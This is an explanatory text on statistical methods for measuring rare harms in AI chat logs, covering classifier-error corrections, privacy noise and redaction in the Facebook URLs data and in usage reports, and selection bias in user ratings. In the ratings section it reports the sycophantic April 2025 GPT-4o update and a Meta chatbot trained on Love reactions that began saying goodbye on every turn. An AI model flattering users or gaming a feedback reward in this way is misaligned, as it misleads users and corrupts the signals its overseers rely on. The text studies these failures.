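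In Fiedler's biology test, this method used separate human labels for each model and correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, three times the true figure. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid even when the share of harmful conversations in the labelled set differs from that in the log, provided the classifier's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs a labelled subset that represents the log.

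A simple random subset is still wasteful for rare harms, because 10,000 random conversations would include only about eight severe ones. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, let people label some kinds of conversation more often than others, as long as the probability of choosing each one is known and above zero. Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces the outcome of each conversation with

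Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g),

where g is a prediction based on the machine label and other recorded information, R is 1 if a person labelled the conversation and 0 if not, π is the probability that a person would label it, and Y is the person's label. Dividing by π is the same weighting that corrects for tail sampling.

Suppose people read all 1,615 flagged conversations from the earlier example and a random 1% of the unflagged ones, about 11,600 in total. For simplicity, let g be the classifier's own label. A false flag then contributes 1 + (0 − 1) = 0 to the estimate. A missed severe conversation that turns up in the 1% sample contributes 0 + 100 × (1 − 0) = 100, because it represents itself and 99 others. On average the estimate equals the true 0.077%, with a standard error of about 0.012 points, compared with 0.026 for a simple random sample of the same size. Reading 3.8% of the unflagged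 conversations would reduce the standard error to 0.006 points with about 39,000 labels in total, whereas measuring specificity well enough to get the same precision took 400,000.

The method also works when the classifier's error rates differ between versions. In the warmer-model example, people would read 1,116 flagged conversations per million from the old version and 1,615 from the new, and find about 616 severe ones in each. The analyst can then compare the average of Ỹ between versions, or use Ỹ as the outcome in a regression. A regression that uses the machine labels instead can give badly wrong results even when most labels are right. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with 90% accurate labels, only 40% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

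All this depends on people reading a random sample of the log, which Anthropic's privacy rules restrict for ordinary Claude traffic. Users who press a feedback button share their conversation, but they select themselves, so the probability π is unknown. An error rate measured on those conversations may also be wrong for ordinary ones, because the two groups differ. Haiku passed on about 22% of the feedback conversations for full rating, compared with 7% of ordinary ones.

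### Harmful conversations with good ratings

For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may like such conversations in the short term, which would be a problem for any company that trains its models on ratings. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

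The way Opus labeled conversations could produce part of this pattern. Under its instructions, a user's objections are a reason to choose a lower severity level. A dubious claim from Claude may therefore count as severe if the user accepts it but not if the user argues. Users who accept what Claude tells them probably also press thumbs-up more often, so the label and the rating would be related even if the distortion had no effect on satisfaction. Similarly, expressions of regret are among the signs that someone acted against their values, which is how Sharma and colleagues explain the low ratings in those cases.

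Labelling only Claude's messages, with the user's replies hidden, would reduce the problem. To find out whether distortion itself raises ratings, Anthropic would also need to know how the same user would have rated a more careful answer, which the log does not contain. Another difficulty is that users choose which conversations to rate.

### The rise in the feedback data

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by classifying 563,612 user-rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period and increased sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

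The new models probably don't fully explain the rise, despite its timing. It unfolded over several months, and Sharma and colleagues would have expected an immediate jump if the releases alone had caused it. They also found that risky subjects, such as relationships and mental health, had become more common. This shift can explain only part of the trend, because the rate of flags also rose within those subjects.

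More generous ratings explain little of the rise in the flagged share. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Even if every flagged conversation had a thumbs-up, this increase would raise the flagged share by only about a tenth. The thumbs-up share also hardly changed between May and June 2025.

A drop in ordinary complaints could matter more. Suppose the classifier flags 40 of 1,000 rated conversations, and 300 of the others are about simple failures, such as broken code. If better models cut those 300 to 100, leaving 800 rated conversations, the flagged share rises from 4% to 5% even though the number flagged is still 40.

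Most of the possible causes could be tested only with data that the study did not have.

| Possible cause of the rise | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Newer models validate users more | Old and new models assigned at random to users in the same weeks |
| Users bring riskier problems, or disclose more | Users' opening messages, rated without Claude's replies |
| The same people come to trust Claude more | The same accounts followed over time |
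| Different people give feedback | A random sample of all conversations from each month, rated or not |
| Fewer ordinary failures attract feedback | The number of flags per thousand conversations of any kind |
| The classifier makes more false flags on newer models' answers | Human labels for a random sample from each month and model |

Sharma and colleagues raise versions of the first five but not the last. They used the same classifier for the whole period, but how often it misclassified Claude's responses could still have changed, because Claude's style differs from one model to the next.

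### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for three kinds of conversation that are about as rare.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

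For suicide, the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, which are shares of conversations and mostly describe what Claude did to a user's beliefs or choices. Counting users also lets false flags accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and one flag is enough to count a user, it would wrongly count 0.1% of people who send 100 messages a week, which is more than the estimate for psychosis and mania.

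In a footnote, OpenAI compares this kind of problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a classifier with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity above 99.992% for most of its flags to be correct. OpenAI does not publish the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers, and says that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

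OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases. They were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether a user was in crisis, so this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the prevalence estimates. It is more relevant to OpenAI's claim that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in live traffic.

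OpenAI uses the same written guidelines to teach the model and to track its behaviour, which creates a risk of differential error. If the new model has learned to add a reassuring sentence about professional help, for example, a classifier may miss more of its bad responses, and the measured rate would fall even though the responses were no better.

In a partly independent check, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o across 677 conversations. This suggests a real improvement, but GPT-4o is an older model and the conversations were chosen to be difficult. To test the 65% figure, clinicians could label a random sample of live responses from before and after the update, without knowing which version wrote them.

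## Privacy noise and redaction in the Facebook URLs data and in AI usage reports

Checking a classifier against human labels requires someone to read conversations, which users often haven't agreed to. A company can release altered records or summaries instead. What an analyst can still learn from them depends largely on whether the company says exactly how it altered them. For example, researchers know how much random error Facebook added to a dataset about links on its platform.

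### The dataset and its noise

King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, describe a dataset of more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses (URLs), each shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. The dataset gives the number of users who viewed, clicked, liked or shared each link, split by month, country, age, gender and, in the US, political leaning. Facebook used differential privacy because it would not release exact counts.

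Differential privacy is a guarantee that the released results would be almost equally likely with or without any single record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let M be a randomised procedure for releasing results, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record. For every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any result by up to about 11%, and at ε = 1, it can multiply that probability by up to about 2.7. δ is a small allowance added to this limit, and is often zero.

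Privacy protection depends on what counts as a record. In the Facebook data, a record is a single action, such as one like. According to Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*, this lets users plausibly deny any action in the data and also gives each user as a whole some protection.

Facebook added random noise to each count, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) gives the standard deviations as 2,228 for views, 22 for likes and 10 for each emoji reaction. Suppose someone knows about every like in a cell except yours, and thinks there is a 50% chance that you liked the link. Seeing the noisy count would raise their chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 50.9%.

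The noise makes individual cells hard to use. A cell with 1,000 true views shows a negative number about a third of the time. Totals are more reliable because the errors partly cancel. A million cells with an average of 50 views each add up to 50 million views, and the noise in that total has a standard deviation of 2.2 million.

However, including cells with no activity adds only noise to a total. In an example from Meta, each link has 3 × 7 × 31 = 651 cells for gender, age and month, so the noise in its total likes has a standard deviation of 22 × √651 ≈ 561. Since most activity comes within a month of the first post, an analyst could use only the first two calendar months, which reduces the standard deviation to about 143.

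### How noise flattens a slope

Suppose an analyst wants to know how the likes in a cell relate to the shares. Let X be the true number of likes and Y the number of shares, with

Y = α + βX + ε,

where ε now stands for everything else that influences shares and is unrelated to X. The data contain W = X + U instead of X, where U is the privacy noise. An ordinary regression of Y on W estimates the slope cov(W, Y) ÷ var(W).

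Because the noise is unrelated to shares, it leaves the numerator unchanged: cov(W, Y) = cov(X, Y) = β var(X). But it adds to the denominator, since var(W) = var(X) + var(U). So

slope = β × var(X) ÷ (var(X) + var(U)).

Under the attenuation formula, the estimated slope is half its true value if true likes vary between cells with a standard deviation of 22, the same as the noise. If they vary with a standard deviation of 220, the estimate is only 1% too small. Noise in Y makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

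As with confounding, more data only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) gives an example with ten simulated pairs of values and strong privacy noise, in which the 95% confidence regions from ordinary regression rarely contained the true coefficients.

### Correcting for the noise

Facebook's noise has a known variance, so an analyst can subtract it:

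corrected slope = cov(W, Y) ÷ (var(W) − var(U)).

Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, adapted methods of this kind, originally developed for natural measurement error, to the URLs data. With several variables, their estimator is

β̃ = (W′W/n − S²)⁻¹ W′y/n.

Here W is a table of the recorded variables with n rows, y is the column of outcomes, and S² is a matrix with the known noise variances on its diagonal. The diagonal of W′W/n contains the average square of each variable, and the other entries contain the average products of pairs of variables. Independent noise inflates only the diagonal, and subtracting S² removes the excess.

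Evans and King (2020), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases, II*, tested an extension to proportions, such as one count's share of a total. They ran 500 simulations at each noise level, each with 100,000 rows and two counts that averaged 10 and 50. Ordinary regression became more biased as the noise in the first count increased, but the corrected estimate stayed approximately unbiased even when that noise was as large as the count's own variation.

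A simulation shows only that a formula works when its assumptions hold. The assumptions about the noise are unusually safe here because Facebook generated the noise. *Differential Privacy for Network Connectedness Indices* (2026) also reports that a similar correction came close to the true slope in real data from Twitch and Amazon after privacy noise was added. The extension to proportions requires moderate noise, but many of Facebook's cells have more noise than views. *Choosing the Right Weights* therefore uses Deming regression to estimate how often viewers react to a link. This method fits a line when both variables contain noise of known size.

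Most measurement error is less convenient, because nobody publishes its variance. Several other methods need different information.

Regression calibration replaces each recorded value with the best guess of the true one. If μ is the average and λ is the attenuation factor var(X) ÷ (var(X) + var(U)), that guess is

μ + λ(W − μ).

This pulls the recorded values towards the average, and a regression on the guesses gives the right slope. The analyst can calculate λ from a known noise variance, or estimate it from a separate set of records that contain both the true and the recorded value. The second option assumes that λ is the same in both sets. Either way, the noise must carry no information about the outcome. Outside linear regression, the correction is usually only approximate.

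Simulation-extrapolation deliberately adds more noise to the data. If the noise and the true predictor have equal variances and the true slope is 1, the recorded data give a slope of 0.5. Doubling the noise variance lowers the slope to 0.33, and tripling it lowers the slope to 0.25. The analyst fits a curve through these points and extends it back to zero noise. This works with almost any kind of analysis, but the analyst must know the noise variance and choose the right curve. The correct curve here gives 1, while a quadratic through the same three points gives only 0.75.

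With a second noisy measurement, we can estimate β without knowing the noise variance. Suppose a phone and a server both time a conversation, and their errors are unrelated to each other and to the outcome. If W₁ and W₂ are the two readings, then cov(W₂, Y) = β var(X) and cov(W₂, W₁) = var(X), so dividing the first by the second gives β. Statisticians call W₂ an instrument. The method fails if the errors share a source, such as a slow network that delays both readings. Facebook could not publish a second noisy copy of every count without weakening its privacy guarantee, because anyone could average the two copies to reduce the noise.

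The table shows how much precision the corrections lose with 10,000 records when the true slope and the variances of X, U and ε are all 1.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the true values | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Regression on the noisy values | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| Subtracting the known noise variance | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Regression calibration, with λ from 1,000 separate records | 1.00 | 0.036 |
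| Simulation-extrapolation with a quadratic curve | 0.75 | 0.013 |
| Second measurement as an instrument | 1.00 | 0.020 |

Subtracting the noise variance makes the standard error 2.2 times as large as it would be with the true values, which is like losing four-fifths of the data. King and Persily similarly compare the effect of the noise to having a large sample instead of the whole dataset. That loss is tolerable with billions of rows, but with a few hundred it might make the estimates too imprecise to use.

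### Noise in a confounder

Attenuation makes a real effect look smaller but leaves an effect of zero at zero, so the direction of the error is predictable. Noise in a confounder, however, can leave a false effect even after adjustment, as the guesses of query difficulty did in the router example.

Suppose that harder tasks lead a model to reason at greater length and also to make worse errors, but that the length of the reasoning has no effect on the errors. Let X be the difficulty, T the length and Y the severity of the errors, with

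T = X + e and Y = bX + ε.

The log contains a noisy measure of difficulty, W = X + U. X, e, ε and U are unrelated to one another, and each has a variance of 1.

A regression of Y on T alone gives cov(T, Y) ÷ var(T) = b/2. This is ordinary confounding. Adjusting for the true difficulty would remove it completely, but the analyst has only W. In this example, T and W are equally good measures of difficulty, so a regression on both gives them the same coefficient, c. That coefficient has to satisfy

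cov(T, Y) = c × var(T) + c × cov(T, W), or b = 2c + c,

so c = b/3. Adjusting for the noisy measure has removed only a third of the false effect. If the noise in W has variance s, the false effect is bs ÷ (1 + 2s), so even a fairly good measure with s = 0.25 leaves b/6.

If longer reasoning actually reduced errors by 0.2b per unit, the regression would even show an increase of 0.13b.

The matrix correction solves this problem if the analyst knows the variance of U. Subtracting it from the variance of W changes the two equations to b = 2c₁ + c₂ and b = c₁ + c₂, where c₁ is the coefficient on T and c₂ is the coefficient on W. The solution is c₁ = 0 and c₂ = b, which is correct. With b = 1, the variance of the estimated effect is again five times what it would be with the true difficulty scores.

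In practice, a difficulty score usually comes from a classifier whose errors nobody has measured. *Causal Inference with Corrupted Data* (2021) covers background variables that are noisy, missing, rounded or privacy-protected. Its method cleans the data, then calculates confidence intervals that account for the cleaning. The method still requires limits on how large the errors can be.

### The rule of 100 shares

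The URLs data omit links with fewer than about 100 public shares (Facebook also added noise to this cutoff), partly to protect material such as private photo albums. This omission has caused more trouble than the noise in at least one important case.

In *Research note*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) compared the Facebook URLs data with a representative panel of US desktop users run by the market research company Nielsen. In December 2018, fake news received 10% of clicks in the Facebook data but 2.5% in the panel. They then looked for the panel's links in Facebook's data.

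| Type of link | Share of panel clicks | Links also in Facebook's data | Share of clicks after removing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 84% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 50% | 39% |
| Not news | 74% | 23% | 55% |

The last column follows from the other two. Of every 100 clicks in the panel, the threshold keeps about 2.1 on fake news (2.5 × 0.84), 12 on other news and 17 on everything else. Fake news therefore makes up 2.1 of the 31.1 clicks kept, or 7%. The threshold keeps a larger fraction of fake news because people share it publicly more often than they share, for example, a link to a shop.

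The remaining gap between 7% and 10% arose because Facebook had accidentally left out users with no detectable political leaning, who make up about half of its US users. Facebook announced the error in September 2021. Allen and colleagues report in an addendum to their research note that the figure fell from 10% to 7% with the corrected data. The corrected figure matches the simulated threshold and makes the overstatement about threefold instead of fourfold.

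An analyst with only the URLs data could not have discovered either problem. An analyst who knew the 84%, 50% and 23% figures could weight the surviving links to undo the threshold, but those figures came from the outside panel and may not apply to other years. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* finds that changes to Facebook's feed ranking interacted with the cutoff and produced patterns that researchers could mistake for social trends, including an effect of the COVID-19 pandemic.

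### What Clio removes

Usage reports from AI companies have similar thresholds and often remove much more. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses to study conversations without having staff read them.

Clio first records features of each conversation, such as its length, language and topic. A language model writes the topic summary, with instructions to omit private information. Clio then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, groups similar ones into clusters, and drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, also with private information left out, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include details that could identify a business with 15 employees.

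In its developers' tests, Clio recovered the topics of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. These results support using Clio to describe common uses of Claude. They provide much less support for using it to study rare faults, which errors at a 6% rate could easily outnumber.

Redaction can also remove evidence of the cause. Liu and colleagues quote a Clio prompt that instructs the model to omit all proper nouns. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong doses because it confuses two medicines with similar brand names. The summary might describe a question about a safe dose without the names that explain the error.

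A minimum cluster size can instead hide a fault until enough conversations show it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of a cutoff. If a new model version raised the number of conversations with a certain fault from 5 to 45 a month, a report with that cutoff would show no such cluster in either month. If the number then rose to 55, the fault would seem new. The conversations might also be grouped into a larger cluster with a harmless title, and the report would then not show their number at all.

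### Google's systems

Urania, developed by Google researchers, resembles Clio but has a mathematical privacy guarantee. It finds cluster centres with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small. In each remaining cluster, a language model labels a sample of conversations with up to five keywords each, chosen from a fixed list of perhaps 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description from the top keywords alone.

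The final model receives no conversations, so it cannot reveal a name that an earlier model failed to remove. However, the noise may let an empty cluster pass the size test, and Urania then picks keywords for it at random. The final report could therefore describe conversations that never took place. The privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a person who has had hundreds.

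A Google study of image requests, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), uses Urania and notes that evaluators preferred its summaries to non-private ones. This tests how the summaries read, but an investigator would also want to know how often they miss a particular fault.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter system that Google uses for AI features on people's phones. It processes data in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot look into, and only differentially private results leave them. According to slides from a 2026 USENIX talk, the system uses ε = 1 per user for discovering labels, and production jobs run Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on up to about 100,000 inputs at a time.

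This protects users very well, but nobody can compare the small model's labels with the original text. An analyst can therefore correct a count for the noise but not for the model's mistakes. It would help if some users agreed to share a random sample of their data, as long as they were similar to those who refused.

Private reports may also omit the comparison needed to answer a causal question. According to *SHIP* (2026), most existing methods for discovering categories privately treat each attribute separately and release a noisy count for each. Suppose a report lists 500,000 conversations for each of two model versions and 1,000 harmful conversations in total. All 1,000 could have come from one version, or 500 from each, so an investigator would need the number of harmful conversations for each version to compare them.

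### Why analysts cannot undo redaction

An analyst knows how likely Facebook's noise is to turn any true count into each recorded count. The analyst can therefore estimate the average, the variance or a regression slope for the original data, but cannot recover the original value of a single cell. The same is true of Urania's cluster sizes if Google publishes them with the noise settings.

To undo redaction in the same way, an analyst would need the probability of each possible summary for each possible conversation. These probabilities depend on the model, the prompt and the subject of the conversation, and can change whenever the company updates the model. The errors are also unlikely to average zero or to be unrelated to harm, because conversations about health or crime contain more of the details that the model has to remove. Measuring these errors would again require people to read the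 original conversations.

Analysts can't always recover removed data, even when they know the exact rule used to remove it. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), Facebook removed text matching common patterns of email addresses and phone numbers from the links before releasing the URLs data. Knowing every pattern would not let an analyst recover the addresses or numbers. From a published cutoff of 50, an analyst can infer that a missing cluster had between 0 and 49 conversations, but not which counts in that range are more likely.

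### The case for accepting the loss

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and exposing these details can cause severe and permanent harm. Removing names is often not enough to prevent that harm. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy-Protected Data* (Evans, King and colleagues, 2023) argues for mathematical privacy guarantees because simple de-identification has been failing.

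Without privacy noise, companies may release no data at all. King and Persily disagreed with Facebook's strict reading of privacy law, but they point out that it was Facebook that had paid a five-billion-dollar fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Weak privacy protection could also make logs less complete, if users who fear exposure opt out or delete the conversations that matter most to an investigation.

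For simple counts, the loss of accuracy can be very small. Suppose the old version of a model produces 30 severe conversations in a month and the new one produces 60. Protecting each conversation with ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 on each count. Chance alone makes these counts vary by about 5 and 8, so the privacy noise adds little to the uncertainty. Protecting a whole user, who might contribute up to 20 severe conversations, requires noise with a standard deviation of about 28 on each count. That gives a standard deviation of about 40 on the difference, which is enough to hide the increase.

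Analyzing the original records in a protected environment and adding noise only to the results usually loses the least accuracy. But the privacy loss from each query adds up, which limits how many can be answered. If fifty comparisons share a total ε of 1 equally, each gets 0.02, and every count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 71, even if the guarantee covers only single conversations. Meta gives this limit as its reason for not supplying all the summary statistics that researchers requested. An investigator who has no idea what went wrong may use up the privacy budget before finding the cause, while one who already suspects the new version can ask a single precise question.

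## Rating buttons and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

A rating button avoids most of these privacy problems because users decide what to report, but the company learns only about the people who choose to press it. In April 2025, OpenAI used such ratings to both train and test an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

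### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a set of changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts.

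An A/B test on a small number of users also went well. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred the responses of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company went with the test results and launched the update on April 24 and 25.

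Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o on Monday.

### Several changes at once

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2 was more cautious, giving an "early assessment" that several changes may have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

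Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes can interact, as the lines of Claude Code's system prompt did. Suppose a flattering answer initially scores one point below an honest one in the combined reward, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4 points. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 points after one change and by 0.2 after two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training starts to favour it. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions of the model, and OpenAI does not report having done this.

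The rollback reversed all of the update's changes at once, so it provides little evidence about which one made the model sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. A reward signal introduced in April can't have caused that earlier sycophancy, although OpenAI's first statement suggests that the company was already using ratings in other ways.

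### Who presses the button

There is good evidence that ratings are missing not at random. Whether users rate an answer depends on what they thought of it and on its tone.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's chatbot. Users gave it to about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about topics such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often to say goodbye. Messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. By contrast, users' written reactions are more often negative than positive. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found negative feedback in 17%, positive feedback in 1% and neither in the rest.

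Measuring this selection properly requires the opinions of people who would normally say nothing. The best-known data of this kind come from Yahoo! Music, an internet radio service. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked its users in 2006 to rate ten songs each, drawn at random from a set of 1,000. For 5,400 of these users, they compared the answers with ratings the same people had chosen to give while listening. Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs users had chosen to rate.

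The difference came mostly from which songs people rated, rather than from people rating more harshly in a survey, because about 1,700 ratings existed in both forms for the same user and song, and they agreed well.

With both kinds of rating, the probability that a user rates a song worth v stars follows from a simple division:

P(rated | v stars) = P(rated and v stars) ÷ P(v stars).

The numerator comes from the ordinary log and the denominator from the random songs. Marlin and colleagues estimated that users rated 1.4% of the songs they would give one star, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. These probabilities also reflect what people heard, because the station adapted to their tastes and seldom played songs they hated. In the same study, 78% of users said they "very often" rated songs they hated.

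So selection made music look better than it was, but it could make a chatbot look either better or worse. An analyst can't work out which from general principles, and the direction may differ between two versions of the same model.

### How the worse version wins

Suppose a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a model. Version A satisfies 80% of its users and version B satisfies 70%. Dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 6% of the time with either version. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 2% of the time with A and 4% of the time with B, perhaps because B is more effusive and people tend to respond in kind.

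| Per 1,000 users | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 800 | 700 |
| Thumbs-up | 16 | 28 |
| Dissatisfied | 200 | 300 |
| Thumbs-down | 12 | 18 |
| Thumbs-up share of ratings | 57% | 61% |

Version B leads by almost four points although it is ten points worse. With a million users on each version, chance is very unlikely to produce a lead that large.

Random assignment does not prevent this because users rate after they have been using their version, and the version influences who rates. Let S(a) be 1 if a user would be satisfied under version a, and R(a) be 1 if that user would leave a rating. Thanks to the randomisation, a comparison of all users would correctly estimate P(S(a) = 1) for each version. The thumbs-up share instead estimates

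P(S(a) = 1 | R(a) = 1).

For each version, this is an average over the people who would rate that version, and those groups differ between A and B. Half of B's thumbs-ups come from satisfied users who would not have rated it if satisfied users rated B as rarely as they rate A. Statisticians call this problem selection after treatment.

The odds show when it reverses a result. If r₁ and r₀ are the probabilities that satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating, then

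odds of a thumbs-up among ratings = (true odds of satisfaction) × (r₁ ÷ r₀).

The formula for tail sampling applies here too, with users in place of the sampler. A's true odds are 4 and B's are 2.33. The factor r₁ ÷ r₀ is one third for A and two thirds for B, and multiplying by it gives odds of 1.33 and 1.56. If the factor were one third for both, the shares would be 57% and 44%, which are both far too low, but A would still correctly rank higher. The order reverses when B's factor is more than 1.71 times A's (4 ÷ 2.33), which happens when B's satisfied users rate more than about 3.4% of the time.

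Counting thumbs-ups per user instead is worse, since B gets 2.8% and A 1.6%. Counting thumbs-downs per user ranks the versions correctly, with 1.8% for B and 1.2% for A, but only because dissatisfied users were equally likely to give one under both versions. If B's agreeable tone made its dissatisfied users less likely to do so, at 3.5% rather than 6%, B would also get fewer thumbs-downs than A.

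Meta ran a real test with a similar ambiguity. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, trained versions of a chatbot partly on its scores, and randomly assigned users to the different versions. The version with the most weight on Love received 28% more of these reactions than the baseline. Its average helpfulness score, from a separate reward model trained on expert judgments, fell by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye on every turn.

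The experiment shows that the training caused more Love reactions, but not how much of the increase came from happier users and how much from users who were merely more inclined to react. The extra farewells explain little of the increase. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to get a reaction, two extra farewells per hundred messages would raise the reaction rate by about 2%. The researchers also noticed a more cheerful tone, which could have made users happier or just more inclined to react.

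### Weighting by the chance of a response

Inverse-probability weighting, which corrects for tail sampling, also works for ratings if they are missing at random. For example, if users rate 1% of answers about code and 5% of personal advice, whatever they think of the answer, weighting each code rating by 100 and each advice rating by 20 removes the bias.

The same method doesn't help in the A/B example. If all requests are of one kind, the log shows only that 2.8% of A's users left a rating, so every rating of A gets the same weight and A's thumbs-up share stays at 57%. The correct weights for A are 50 for a thumbs-up (1 ÷ 0.02) and about 17 for a thumbs-down (1 ÷ 0.06), but the analyst can't calculate them without knowing how many of the users who left no rating were satisfied.

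For version A, the log contains two facts, a thumbs-up from 1.6% of users and a thumbs-down from 1.2%. If q is the share who are satisfied, these facts give

q × r₁ = 1.6% and (1 − q) × r₀ = 1.2%.

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. The true values (q = 80%, r₁ = 2%, r₀ = 6%) fit both equations, but so do the values for a version that satisfies half of its users (q = 50%, r₁ = 3.2%, r₀ = 2.4%). The analyst could still report bounds.

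In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) demonstrated the problem on about 10,000 model responses that GPT-4 had scored for quality. They treated the scores as the truth, sorted the prompts into 18 topics, and simulated users who rated only some responses. When satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic were equally likely to rate, weighting by topic came within 0.2 percentage points of the true quality. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the thumbs-up share was 26%, and weighting raised it only to 38%, still well below the true value of 62%.

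Morandi and Viswanathan's own method adds assumptions about how often users rate. It estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%, which would be too wide for choosing between versions that differ by ten points. They argue that a company can get the necessary rates from its feedback channel without any labels. That seems too optimistic, because a feedback channel shows thumbs-ups per message, whereas the method needs thumbs-ups per satisfied user. The simulation also favoured the method, whose assumed rate for satisfied users centred on 7%, the midpoint of the range that the simulation drew from.

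### Selection models

The economist James Heckman developed another approach in the 1970s, for problems such as estimating the wages that people without jobs would earn. A selection model has one equation for the outcome and one for whether anybody observes it. Applied to a numerical satisfaction score Y, these are

Y = βX + u, and the user leaves a rating if γZ + v > 0.

X stands for recorded features of the conversation, Z for whatever influences the decision to rate, and u and v for everything unrecorded. If u and v are correlated, the ratings are missing not at random. Assuming that both follow a normal distribution, with a variance of 1 for v, the average score among people who rate is

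E[Y | rated] = βX + ρσ × φ(γZ) ÷ Φ(γZ),

where ρ is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of u, and φ and Φ are the height of the normal curve and the area under it up to that point. The last term is the selection bias. The model estimates it together with β and removes it.

To do this reliably, Z must include something that affects whether users leave a rating but not how satisfied they are. Otherwise the same features appear in both equations, and only the assumed shape of the curve separates the bias from the real effect of X. Such a variable is hard to find in a log, but a company can create one by making the rating request more prominent for a random half of users.

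Suppose a pop-up raises the response rate for version A from 2.8% to 20%, and the thumbs-up share rises from 57% to 67%. The higher share shows that the most eager raters are unusually dissatisfied. A selection model for yes-or-no outcomes, with normal errors, would extend the trend to a response rate of 100% and estimate the correct thumbs-up share of 80%.

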